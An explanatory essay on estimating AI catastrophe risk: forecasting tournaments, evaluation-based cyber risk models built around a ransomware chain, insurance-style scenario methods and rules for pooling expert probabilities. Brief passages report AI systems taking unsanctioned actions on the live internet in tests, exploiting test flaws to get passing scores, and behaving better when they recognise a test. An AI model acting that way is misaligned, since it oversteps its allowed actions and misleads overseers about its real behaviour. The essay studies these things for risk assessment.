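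Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress than experts do, on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that would take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete at that rate took a person 1.5 hours. The two groups had nearly the same forecast for the end of the year, with experts expecting 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5.

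Past underestimates of progress are a reason to raise estimates of risk, but perhaps not by much. In the earlier example, a person who gave rapid progress a 25% chance arrived at a 4% risk of mass death by 2100. Doubling that chance to 50% raises the risk to 6%. The larger uncertainty is whether rapid progress would lead to a catastrophe, and forecasts of mathematics contests and software tasks do not test that. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of extinction risk.

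Rare events make it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. A common measure is the Brier score, in which the penalty for a question is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 1% has a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.01% has a penalty of 0.00000001. Both penalties are close to zero, although the forecasts differ by a factor of 100.

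If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, the event not happening favours the lower forecast by a ratio of only 0.9999 to 0.99, or about 1.01. It would take about 300 independent questions of this kind, all without the event, to favour the lower forecaster by 20 to one. Nobody has 300 independent chances to observe an AI catastrophe, and success on questions with probabilities between 20% and 80% is weak evidence that someone can tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%.

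Most participants will not live to see the outcome of questions about the year 2100, so the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. This gives participants a reason to think carefully about a distant event, and it works well if careful people tend to get close to the truth. But a participant who was sure all the others were wrong would still have earned the most by predicting their answer.

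## Risk estimates built from tests of AI models

A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% has combined many judgements into one number, so a critic can't tell which of them to dispute. An alternative is to divide the path to harm into steps and estimate the probability of each, using tests of AI models where they are relevant. The result is an evaluation-based probability, and anyone can inspect the assumptions behind it.

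The chain is needed because a test score measures a model's skill, not the probability or amount of harm. Cybench, a widely used test of hacking skill, has 40 puzzles like those set in hacking competitions. The damage from a model that solves 60% of them depends on how many criminals use it, how often they attack, how well their targets are defended and how much each victim loses. A small improvement in the score could matter a great deal if criminals lack one technical skill, but a large one may change very little if they are mainly short of victims who will pay.

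Most developers add certain safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) says that this practice never measures the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it. Trials that compare attackers with and without AI would measure the risk more directly, but they are expensive, can't realistically include a government's best hackers, and cover only models that already exist.

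### From a scenario to a distribution

SaferAI, a research group that works on AI risk management, published the cyber report in December 2025 together with a general method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by choosing scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. They then estimate the damage without AI, choose tests that bear on each part of the scenario, and ask experts how the estimates would change if attackers had a model that passed them. The calculation has four parts:

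Expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The cyber report has nine scenarios. In the simplest, an amateur uses deceptive emails to redirect a company's payments, and in the most sophisticated, a state steals weapons designs. One of the most destructive is an attack on a large electricity company that cuts power to about a million customers. None ends in mass death, so the report is better evidence about the method than about the probability of catastrophe.

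An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 groups, and multiply:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the step before.

They arrange all these quantities in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it. The hardest test task that the AI can solve is at the top, with arrows leading to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. If a new model solves a harder task, the analyst changes the top entry and the network updates the other quantities.

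Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, and a computer fits a curve to each range. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. If it combined values from different experts, it would often pair one person's high estimate of the number of attackers with another's low estimate of damage, and the total would look more certain than it is.

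The result is a distribution for average annual damage, not for the damage in any one year. A range of $50 million to $500 million would reflect the experts' uncertainty about the average, and damage in a single year could be far more than $500 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, in which rare disasters account for much of the average, and that experts find such tails hard to estimate intuitively. They suggest modelling the tails separately. Without that step, the method doesn't give the chance that losses exceed some catastrophic amount.

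### One ransomware model

The most fully documented scenario is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. A criminal group of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in software connected to the internet, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands money. These are the estimates without AI:

| Quantity | Low (5th percentile) | Best estimate | High (95th percentile) |
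|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Breaking in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding valuable systems and files | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
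| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Ransom, averaged over all victims | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Two preparatory steps have a probability of 100%, because a company can't stop criminals from scanning the internet or buying tools. The best estimates for the other nine steps multiply to 6.4%. Ten groups that each made 200 attempts a year would then succeed 128 times. At $815,000 per victim, the annual damage would be about $104 million.

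That figure is too low as an average, because the high estimates are further from the best guesses than the low ones are. A rough correction is to use (low + 4 × best + high) / 6 for each quantity, which raises the average number of groups from 10 to 13.5 and the annual damage to about $160 million. The computer simulation makes the same kind of correction with properly fitted curves.

To estimate that there are ten groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, their term for groups that rent ransomware from its makers. They assume that 200 of these have the right size and skill, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, and that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data. Surveys suggest that about 29% of attackers enter through software flaws, which leaves roughly nine groups, which they round to ten. With other plausible shares, the answer could be one or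 40.

The number of attempts is less well supported. Three methods gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and Murray and colleagues chose 200, mainly because a group of ten has limited time. The figure of 350 assumes that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year and that 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, it would be about 550. But some of the records used to estimate three or four successes count them per affiliate, and in this model an affiliate is the whole group. If the whole group has only three or four successes a year, the same calculation gives 35 attempts. Both 35 and 550 are outside the range of 75 to 500.

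### What the experts disagreed about

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part, following the IDEA protocol described earlier. In each round, each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, and gave a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. Because this took so much work, the experts did it for only one of the nine scenarios.

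To save time, they didn't reconsider steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. This limits the estimated overall chance of success to 59%, about nine times the figure without AI, even if AI made all the other steps certain.

Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacking groups or the damage, varied much more than estimates of probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the AI's assumed capability increased, while the spread for probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. A 60% chance of breaking in can rise by at most two thirds, but ten groups could become 12 or 200. Murray and colleagues mention this explanation, and also think that experts are unsure what success on very hard test tasks implies for real attacks. A minimum on the probability of success would not reduce the largest disagreements, which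 are about how many attackers there will be and how much harm they will do.

The experts' reasons explain some of the spread. Several doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because the main obstacle isn't technical. LockBit, for example, once the leading ransomware maker, required a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates. Others expected newcomers to use old, freely available ransomware. On the number of attempts, some experts pointed out that AI could take over the slowest technical work, while others thought groups would hold back to avoid police attention. Among the probabilities, one of the sharpest disagreements was over whether victims would pay, since skill at hacking puzzles is weak evidence of skill at negotiation.

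Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts with unusual views gave wider ranges, as someone aware of being in a minority might. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when they disagreed with everyone else. These correlations measure consistency within the group and can't show who was right. One expert gave a value for the world with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently having overlooked the starting figure, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability.

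### Language models as estimators

For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect come from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five kinds of security specialist. A human expert checked the answers for implausible ones. Both people and the model assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates for it can be compared.

The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. These errors compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the estimates for the number of groups, the attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be only 2.7% of the correct figure. In the full calculation, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in risk than the model's did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

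The model's answers in its five roles also agreed more closely than the nine people's answers did. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five sets of answers came from the same system. Some of its estimates fell when the AI in the scenario became more capable, although under the instructions the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues offer possible explanations, including that the model may rank the difficulty of test tasks better than they did.

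Taken literally, the results imply that the best AI available in late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies. The apparent reductions are partly a side effect of narrow ranges. In the ransomware example, the number of groups has a best estimate of 10, a range of 1 to 40 and an average of about 13.5. If a language model kept the best estimate at 10 but gave a range of 8 to 12, the average would fall to 10 and the expected damage would drop by about a quarter.

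Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as identifying which steps of an attack deserve more defence. That is sensible, but comparisons between scenarios also depend on language-model estimates. Eight of the scenarios have no human benchmark, and the bias in the estimated quantities may differ between scenarios.

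### What a failure rate in a test means

Some tests measure unwanted behaviour directly. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that 10 of 122 test runs included unsanctioned actions on the live internet. That is 8.2%. Unlike the zero-failure records discussed earlier, this one has enough failures for an ordinary confidence interval. Wilson's formula works well for small proportions:

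Limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The limits are 4.5% and 14.4%.

They are valid only if the runs are independent, but test runs often share a task, a set of instructions or a software environment. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the runs came in groups of ten, with one task per group and a correlation of 0.3 between results within a group. The 122 runs would then carry as much information as 122 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 33, independent runs, and the interval would widen to between 2.7% and 22%.

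More runs would narrow the interval, but it would still describe the rate only under the conditions of the test. AISI gave the model internet access and switched off the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. In ordinary use, the classifiers are on, and many tasks give a model no reason to go beyond its instructions. If the classifiers stopped nine in ten unsanctioned actions, a rate of 8.2% would fall to 0.8%, but this test didn't measure how many they stop.

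A low rate per run can still produce many incidents. A model that takes an average of one unsanctioned action per 10,000 runs would take about 1,000 over ten million runs. Later steps in the chain cover how many of these would do serious harm.

### How one scoring choice can change the answer

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on one scoring choice, and METR described the figures as not robust. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in 100 attempts a model completes a task properly 40 times, fails 30 times and gets a passing score 30 times by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its success rate is 40% if the exploits count as failures, 57% if they are discarded and 70% if they count as successes.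 Because the time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, the scoring choice determines whether the task counts as within the model's reach.

SaferAI's method contains a choice of the same kind. One of its two tests, BountyBench, uses real software flaws, which Murray and colleagues ranked from 1 (easiest) to 47. The best system they knew of had found the flaws ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The network needs a single level below which the AI can supposedly do every task. To set it, Murray and colleagues added the five ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed below 113. They stopped at 14, where the sum is 105. Using the hardest task solved would have put the level at 41, while requiring success on every easier task would have put it at zero, since the system missed the easiest one.

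The human experts had assessed only five of these tasks, so Murray and colleagues had to choose one of those five at or below level 14. The task they used is ranked 13 in their text but 16 in their table. If the table is right, under their own rule they would have chosen the task ranked third and estimated a smaller risk from current AI.

### What makes these estimates too low or too high

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If it recognised 80% of tests and always behaved well in those, a true failure rate of 10% would appear as 2%. Weak testing also understates capability. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time, so a test with a single attempt understates what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve. Better tools and instructions can also raise a model's performance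 after the test.

Treating linked steps as independent also makes an estimate too low, as with the operators' mistakes at nuclear plants. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of all companies are poorly defended, and each step succeeds against them 90% of the time. The other half are well defended, and each step succeeds against them 30% of the time. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying five such steps gives 7.8%. But the true share of successful attacks is 29.6%, almost four times higher, because an attacker who gets through the first step has probably found a poorly defended company. Murray and colleagues address this by asking experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, which works only if the experts make the adjustment.

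Scenarios that nobody has modelled count as zero in the total. The nine cyber models cover only part of the possible attacks, and Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach. For catastrophic risk, this omission could easily outweigh all the others.

Other assumptions push the estimates up. In the cyber models, every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI, on the grounds that determined people can currently get around most safeguards. If only one attacker in four had that access, the damage added by AI would fall by roughly three quarters. The models also leave out defenders' responses, because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That is reasonable over a few months but less so over several years, when companies could use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The experts also had to assume that an AI at a given test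 level could do every easier task, although real systems fail some of them.

These errors don't cancel predictably. An analyst can account for some of them by adding estimated factors to the chain, such as the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. Missing scenarios are harder to account for because they have no estimates to multiply.

### Severity when no event exists

Even for a common crime, the size of the loss is uncertain, and an AI catastrophe has no past payments to survey. To estimate the average ransom, Murray and colleagues started with a typical payment of $106,000 from one survey. They treated this as the median and multiplied it by the previous survey's ratio of mean to median, which gave about $550,000. Other sources put the average for companies of all sizes between $550,000 and $2.73 million.

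Insurers have some practice with this problem. In 2024, the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The bomb would contain 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium, which the wind would carry about ten kilometres. No such attack had happened, but each insurer could look up which buildings and workers it covered in the area and estimate the damage, lost business and medical costs. An insurer can estimate these losses without knowing how likely the attack is.

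Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar routine for AI. One group writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters then estimate a probability and a distribution of losses for each scenario. The groups repeat this, and each learns from the other's work. Carpenter and colleagues conclude from a mathematical model that the two groups should keep their judgements independent. This seems right, since someone who writes a scenario may well find it too convincing.

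Their starting point is a standard insurance model. If events of a certain kind happen at random with an average frequency of λ per year, and the average loss per event is Z, then

Expected loss over t years = λ × t × Z

Suppose the underwriters estimate that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would happen once every 200 years on average and cost $20 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. A second scenario, expected once every 2,000 years with a loss of $1 trillion, adds $500 million a year. An analyst who used only recorded events would have estimated both losses at zero, and one who considered only the first scenario would have missed five sixths of the total.

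The choice of distribution matters as much as the average. In Carpenter and colleagues' simplest model, losses follow an exponential distribution, under which only about one event in 22,000 causes a loss at least ten times the average. Such losses are far more common under the Pareto distribution discussed earlier. Carpenter and colleagues also describe a more flexible model, but underwriters cannot use a formula to determine which distribution fits an event that has never happened. The simple model also assumes that the size of losses is unrelated to their frequency, although more capable AI might increase both.

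Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Writing stories about catastrophes moves events from the third group to the second, so expected losses tend to rise as the work continues. They argue that it can also restrain excessive fear, because it turns a vague worry into a definite sequence of events that underwriters can judge implausible. However, each added detail makes a story less probable, while often making it feel more believable. And if two stories describe nearly the same disaster, adding their expected losses counts it twice. The Atlanta exercise avoided these problems because insurers had a fixed list of policies and only one event to consider. For AI, someone has to decide which people and systems the harm could reach before an underwriter can estimate the losses.

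### Verbal ratings in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which report safety tests of new models and mostly describe risks in words rather than numbers. In the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

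Such ratings have the advantage of being no more precise than the tests support, and they can trigger safeguards even if people disagree about the number of attackers. OpenAI's precaution also resembles a margin of conservatism, because OpenAI chose the higher rating when it was unsure.

But a prediction that uses a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues give that word as an example of a prediction that teaches analysts little, whereas a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage can be compared with later losses. Two developers may also use the same word for very different risks. In the ransomware scenario, a significant increase might mean a 50% rise to $240 million a year or a 20-fold rise to $3.2 billion. Ratings also describe what a model could help someone do, not how many people would try or how often they would succeed.

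Murray and colleagues describe a compromise suggested by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which analysts place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude. A band is easier to defend than an exact figure, and later events can still contradict it. The system card ratings are words with no such scale, so anyone who wants to combine one with a forecaster's 3% estimate must first decide what number the word stands for.

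## Ways to combine differing estimates

Suppose a safety institute asks five experts for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and they answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. Such a spread is not unusual, and answers on extinction in the Persuasion Tournament ranged even more widely. Pooling means combining several probabilities for the same event into one. Common pooling rules give results from 0.06% to 7.2% for these five answers, so whoever picks the rule has much control over the result.

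### Mean, median and geometric mean

The arithmetic mean, also called the linear pool, is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts:

Mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For the five experts it is 7.2%. The median is the middle answer, 1%.

The geometric mean of odds works on a different scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. The analyst multiplies the experts' odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability:

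Pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 0.74%, about a tenth of the arithmetic mean. Forecasters often call this method log-odds averaging because it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

Changing one answer at a time shows which expert drives each result.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
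|---|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 7.2% | 1% | 0.74% |
| Without the 30% expert | 1.5% | 0.55% | 0.27% |
| Without the 0.01% expert | 9.0% | 3% | 2.1% |
| 30% becomes 60% | 13.2% | 1% | 0.95% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 7.2% | 1% | 0.30% |
| 0.01% becomes zero | 7.2% | 1% | 0% |

The expert at 30% accounts for 83% of the arithmetic mean, and the most sceptical expert could move from one in 10,000 to one in a million without visibly changing it. The median is set by the expert at 1%, and the other estimates affect it only if they cross to the other side of 1%. The geometric mean, 0.74%, responds to both the highest and lowest estimates, and by about the same amount here, because 0.01% and 30% are almost equally far from it on a logarithmic scale.

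A single zero forces the geometric pool to zero, whatever the other four forecasters say. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) adopt this as an explicit convention in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, a study of forecasts by language models, but make an exception if another forecaster says 100%. An analyst can instead replace the zero with a very small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. One in a million gives a pooled figure of 0.30%, and one in a billion gives 0.07%. Seven participants in the Persuasion Tournament answered exactly zero to the extinction question, so anyone pooling the tournament's answers geometrically would have had to either accept a result of zero or choose a replacement.

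### What each average assumes

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) examines when each rule gives the correct probability. The arithmetic mean is correct if each estimate describes a different possible situation, only one of which is real. The paper's example is a question about "Cambridge" that could refer to the English or the American city. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. By the same reasoning, if exactly one of the five experts understands AI correctly, and each is equally likely to be that one, the probability of catastrophe is 7.2%.

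The geometric mean of the odds is suitable when everyone has looked at the same evidence and made random errors. If an expert is as likely to double the correct odds as to halve them, the geometric mean cancels the errors because it averages the logarithms of the odds, while the arithmetic mean comes out too high.

The geometric mean also has a property called external Bayesianity: it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after the analyst pools their estimates. Suppose all five agree that a new finding triples the odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean rises from 0.74% to 2.2% either way. The arithmetic mean becomes 14.6% if the experts update first, but 18.9% if the analyst pools first and then triples the odds.

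However, geometric pooling can give inconsistent answers when an event has several parts. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, makes this objection with three events, exactly one of which must happen. If three experts each favour a different event, the pooled probability of each event is 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The gap can be much larger for rare events. For example, if one expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe through misuse of AI and 0.1% through loss of control, another gives the reverse, and the two catastrophes cannot both happen, then both experts put the total risk at 10.1%. Taking the geometric mean of their totals also gives 10.1%, but pooling each kind of catastrophe separately gives 1.04% for each, or 2.1% in total. The arithmetic mean gives 10.1% both ways. Anyone who uses the geometric mean therefore has to decide how finely to divide the catastrophe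 before pooling, and this choice may change the result severalfold.

A commenter on the essay offers a counterexample to the arithmetic mean. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. The geometric mean is about one in 20 million. The essay's defender replies with a case that has the same ten estimates, but in which the tenth person is right. The question is whether you will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people judge from the length of the sequence that this is extremely unlikely, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates are identical in the two cases, so an analyst has to know how the experts arrived at them.

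The essay also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not log odds, because expected harm is proportional to probability. Tammet and colleagues describe the usual decision rule, under which a precaution is worth taking if the probability of harm exceeds the precaution's cost as a share of the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs 2% of the loss, the arithmetic mean of the five experts' estimates justifies it, but the median and geometric mean do not. The method of combining estimates can therefore change the decision, but this doesn't show which method is right.

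### Extremizing

Experts with different evidence may together know more than the average of their estimates suggests. Tammet and colleagues give the example of one AI model that receives an image and another that receives the accompanying text. Each starts from a probability of 50% and reaches 80% on its own evidence. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct combined probability is 94%, higher than either estimate.

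An extremized pool allows for this by moving the geometric mean further from 50%:

Extremized odds = (geometric mean of odds)^γ, with γ greater than 1

With two experts, γ = 2 is correct if their evidence is independent and both started from 50%. If they share some evidence, γ should be lower. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Peng and colleagues mention a second justification from that literature, that the probability scale compresses estimates near its ends. Someone who believes the risk is 0.01% has plenty of room to err upwards and almost none to err downwards.

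The pooled probability depends more on the exponent γ than on any one expert's estimate. For the five experts, γ = 1.5 lowers it from 0.74% to 0.064%, and γ = 2 lowers it to 0.0055%. If all five had entirely separate evidence and had started from 50%, γ would be 5 and the pooled probability would be about one in 44 billion.

The trouble is that 50% is a poor starting point for a catastrophe. If two experts start from 50% and independent evidence brings each down to 25%, their combined evidence implies 10%. If they start from 10% and each rises to 25%, it implies 50%. An analyst who extremizes away from 50% would lower the estimate in both cases. Tammet and colleagues correct for this by counting the starting probability π only once. For n experts with independent evidence, the formula is

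Combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ × ((1 − π) / π)^(n − 1)

The result is 0.22% if the five experts all started from 1%, but 96% if they all started from 0.1%, because three of them would then have found strong, independent evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Neither figure is believable, since people who study AI risk read much the same papers, so their evidence isn't independent. But the calculation shows that an analyst who extremizes without knowing where the experts started can adjust the estimate in the wrong direction, and few surveys of AI risk record those starting points.

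### Weights from past performance

All the rules so far count the experts equally. Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to those who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. The pooled probability is a weighted mean:

Pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1

Each expert's weight is proportional to a calibration score multiplied by an information score. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that calibration measures whether the true values fall inside an expert's ranges as often as the expert said they would, and that the information score is higher for narrower ranges. According to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of the field, experts below a chosen threshold receive zero weight.

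In the usual version, experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each seed question. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much as the expert did:

Calibration = P(χ² > 2N × Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / qⱼ))

N is the number of seed questions, sⱼ is the observed share of true values in bin j, qⱼ is the expected share, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score falls steeply as an expert's misses increase. With 20 seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value four times, twice on each side, scores about 0.62. An expert who misses eight times, four on each side, scores 0.006, and so gets about a hundredth of the first expert's weight if both are equally informative.

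Cooke's Classical Model can give almost all the weight to one or two experts. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions. When the method optimized the cutoff below which experts get zero weight, the effective number of experts fell to between 1.2 and 1.5, and the pooled forecasts were little or no better on new questions than an equally weighted average. Without that optimization, the method discarded fewer experts, and its error score was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights.

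Older evidence for Cooke's method is weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which the method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but that comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights.

For the five experts, the result could range from 0.01% to 30%. If the expert at 0.1% gets 70% of the weight based on answers to the seed questions, and the expert at 5% gets the rest, the pooled figure is 1.6%. With the weights reversed, it is 3.5%. The method is most convincing when the seed questions resemble the real one, as when engineers are asked about valves they have tested and then about a new valve. For AI catastrophe, the best available seed questions are about benchmarks, spending or smaller incidents. In the Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on such questions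 was not clearly related to estimates of extinction risk. The questions may still help identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow.

### How the rules perform on real questions

The largest recent comparison of pooling rules uses forecasts by language models, which are easier to collect in bulk than human ones. Peng and colleagues took 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about real events, and formed 1,121 pairs in which both members were less accurate than the best model in their comparison group. For each pooling rule, they checked how often the pooled forecast was at least as accurate as both members, and how often it matched or beat the best model.

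| Rule for a pair of models | At least as accurate as both members | At least as accurate as the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 61.5% | 4.6% |
| Weighted sum, weights learned from past questions | 95.7% | 28.1% |
| Weighted log odds, weights learned from past questions | 91.2% | 7.5% |

Learning the weights mattered much more than choosing between the arithmetic and geometric means. The learned weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. Peng and colleagues learned them from about half of each group's questions, or at least 500 with known answers, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

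Other studies find even smaller differences between the simple rules. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, combined ten forecasts per question and obtained scores of 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1138 with the median and 0.1142 with a mean that drops the highest and lowest forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that log-odds averaging did not consistently beat the arithmetic mean. It points out that the Brier score gives the arithmetic mean an advantage. Because the penalty is a squared error, the penalty for the average forecast can never exceed the average of the individual penalties, which is not guaranteed for log-odds averaging. However, commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* say that medians and log-odds averages have consistently beaten means on yes/no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

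Log-odds averaging has the practical advantage of being less distorted when a forecaster fails to give a real answer. In the agentic study, a failed attempt counts as 50%. If four attempts say 95% and one fails, the arithmetic mean drops by nine percentage points and the log-odds mean by about four. The difference is far larger for rare events. If four experts say 0.1% and a fifth writes 50% to mean "I don't know", the arithmetic mean is 10% and the log-odds mean is 0.4%.

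None of these results is specific to events rarer than 1%, which is where the rules disagree most. Peng and colleagues don't break down their main results by how likely the events were. On the financial questions they analysed separately, the best models had Brier scores between 0.21 and 0.25, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Tammet and colleagues' simulations use sources that are right between 55% and 95% of the time. For estimates of 30% and 60%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds differ by about half a percentage point, so results on such questions are little help in choosing between them for the five experts.

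Researchers could test the rules on rarer events. If forecasters gave the same five answers to each of 44 independent questions, and none of the events happened, the evidence would favour the geometric mean's 0.74% over the arithmetic mean's 7.2% by about 20 to one. There are probably enough suitable questions about bank failures, epidemics or industrial accidents, but researchers would still have to argue that people misjudge AI risk in the same way as those risks.

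### Floors before and after pooling

An analyst who wants to apply a 1% minimum to the five experts' estimates can raise each estimate below 1% to that level before pooling, as input floors do in bank rules, or pool the original estimates and raise the result if it is below 1%.

| Rule | No floor | 1% floor on each expert | 1% floor on the pooled figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.2% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
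| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.74% | 2.9% | 1% |
| Extremized pool, γ = 1.5 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 1% |

A 1% floor on each expert's estimate has a much larger effect if the analyst then takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The floor changes only two of the five answers, raising 0.01% and 0.1% to 1%. Those two answers contribute almost nothing to the arithmetic mean, so raising them adds just 0.4 percentage points. But they greatly lower the geometric mean. Raising them multiplies the product of the odds by about 1,000, which multiplies the geometric mean by the fifth root of 1,000, or about four.

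For any of the three averages, applying the floor to each expert's estimate before averaging never gives a lower result than applying it to the average. Raising an input cannot lower an average, and an average of numbers that are all at least 1% is at least 1%. Extremizing is an exception because it can produce a figure below every input. A regulator who imposed a 1% minimum on each expert's estimate and then accepted an extremized pool would get 0.5%.

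Applying the floor before combining the estimates also changes the experts' recorded answers. It raises the 0.01% estimate by a factor of 100 and makes the three lowest estimates identical. This may be an improvement if the expert who gave 0.01% misunderstood the question, but if they had a good argument, the analyst has discarded it.

Applying the floor after pooling leaves the individual estimates unchanged but hides the effect of the pooling rule. In the table's last column, the median, the geometric mean and the extremized pool all give 1%, although without a floor they differ by a factor of 16. A reader who sees only "1%" can't tell whether it was the middle expert's estimate or the regulator's minimum, and won't know that the arithmetic mean was seven times higher. An institution that uses a floor should publish the individual estimates, the pooling rule and the pooled figure before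 the floor is applied.

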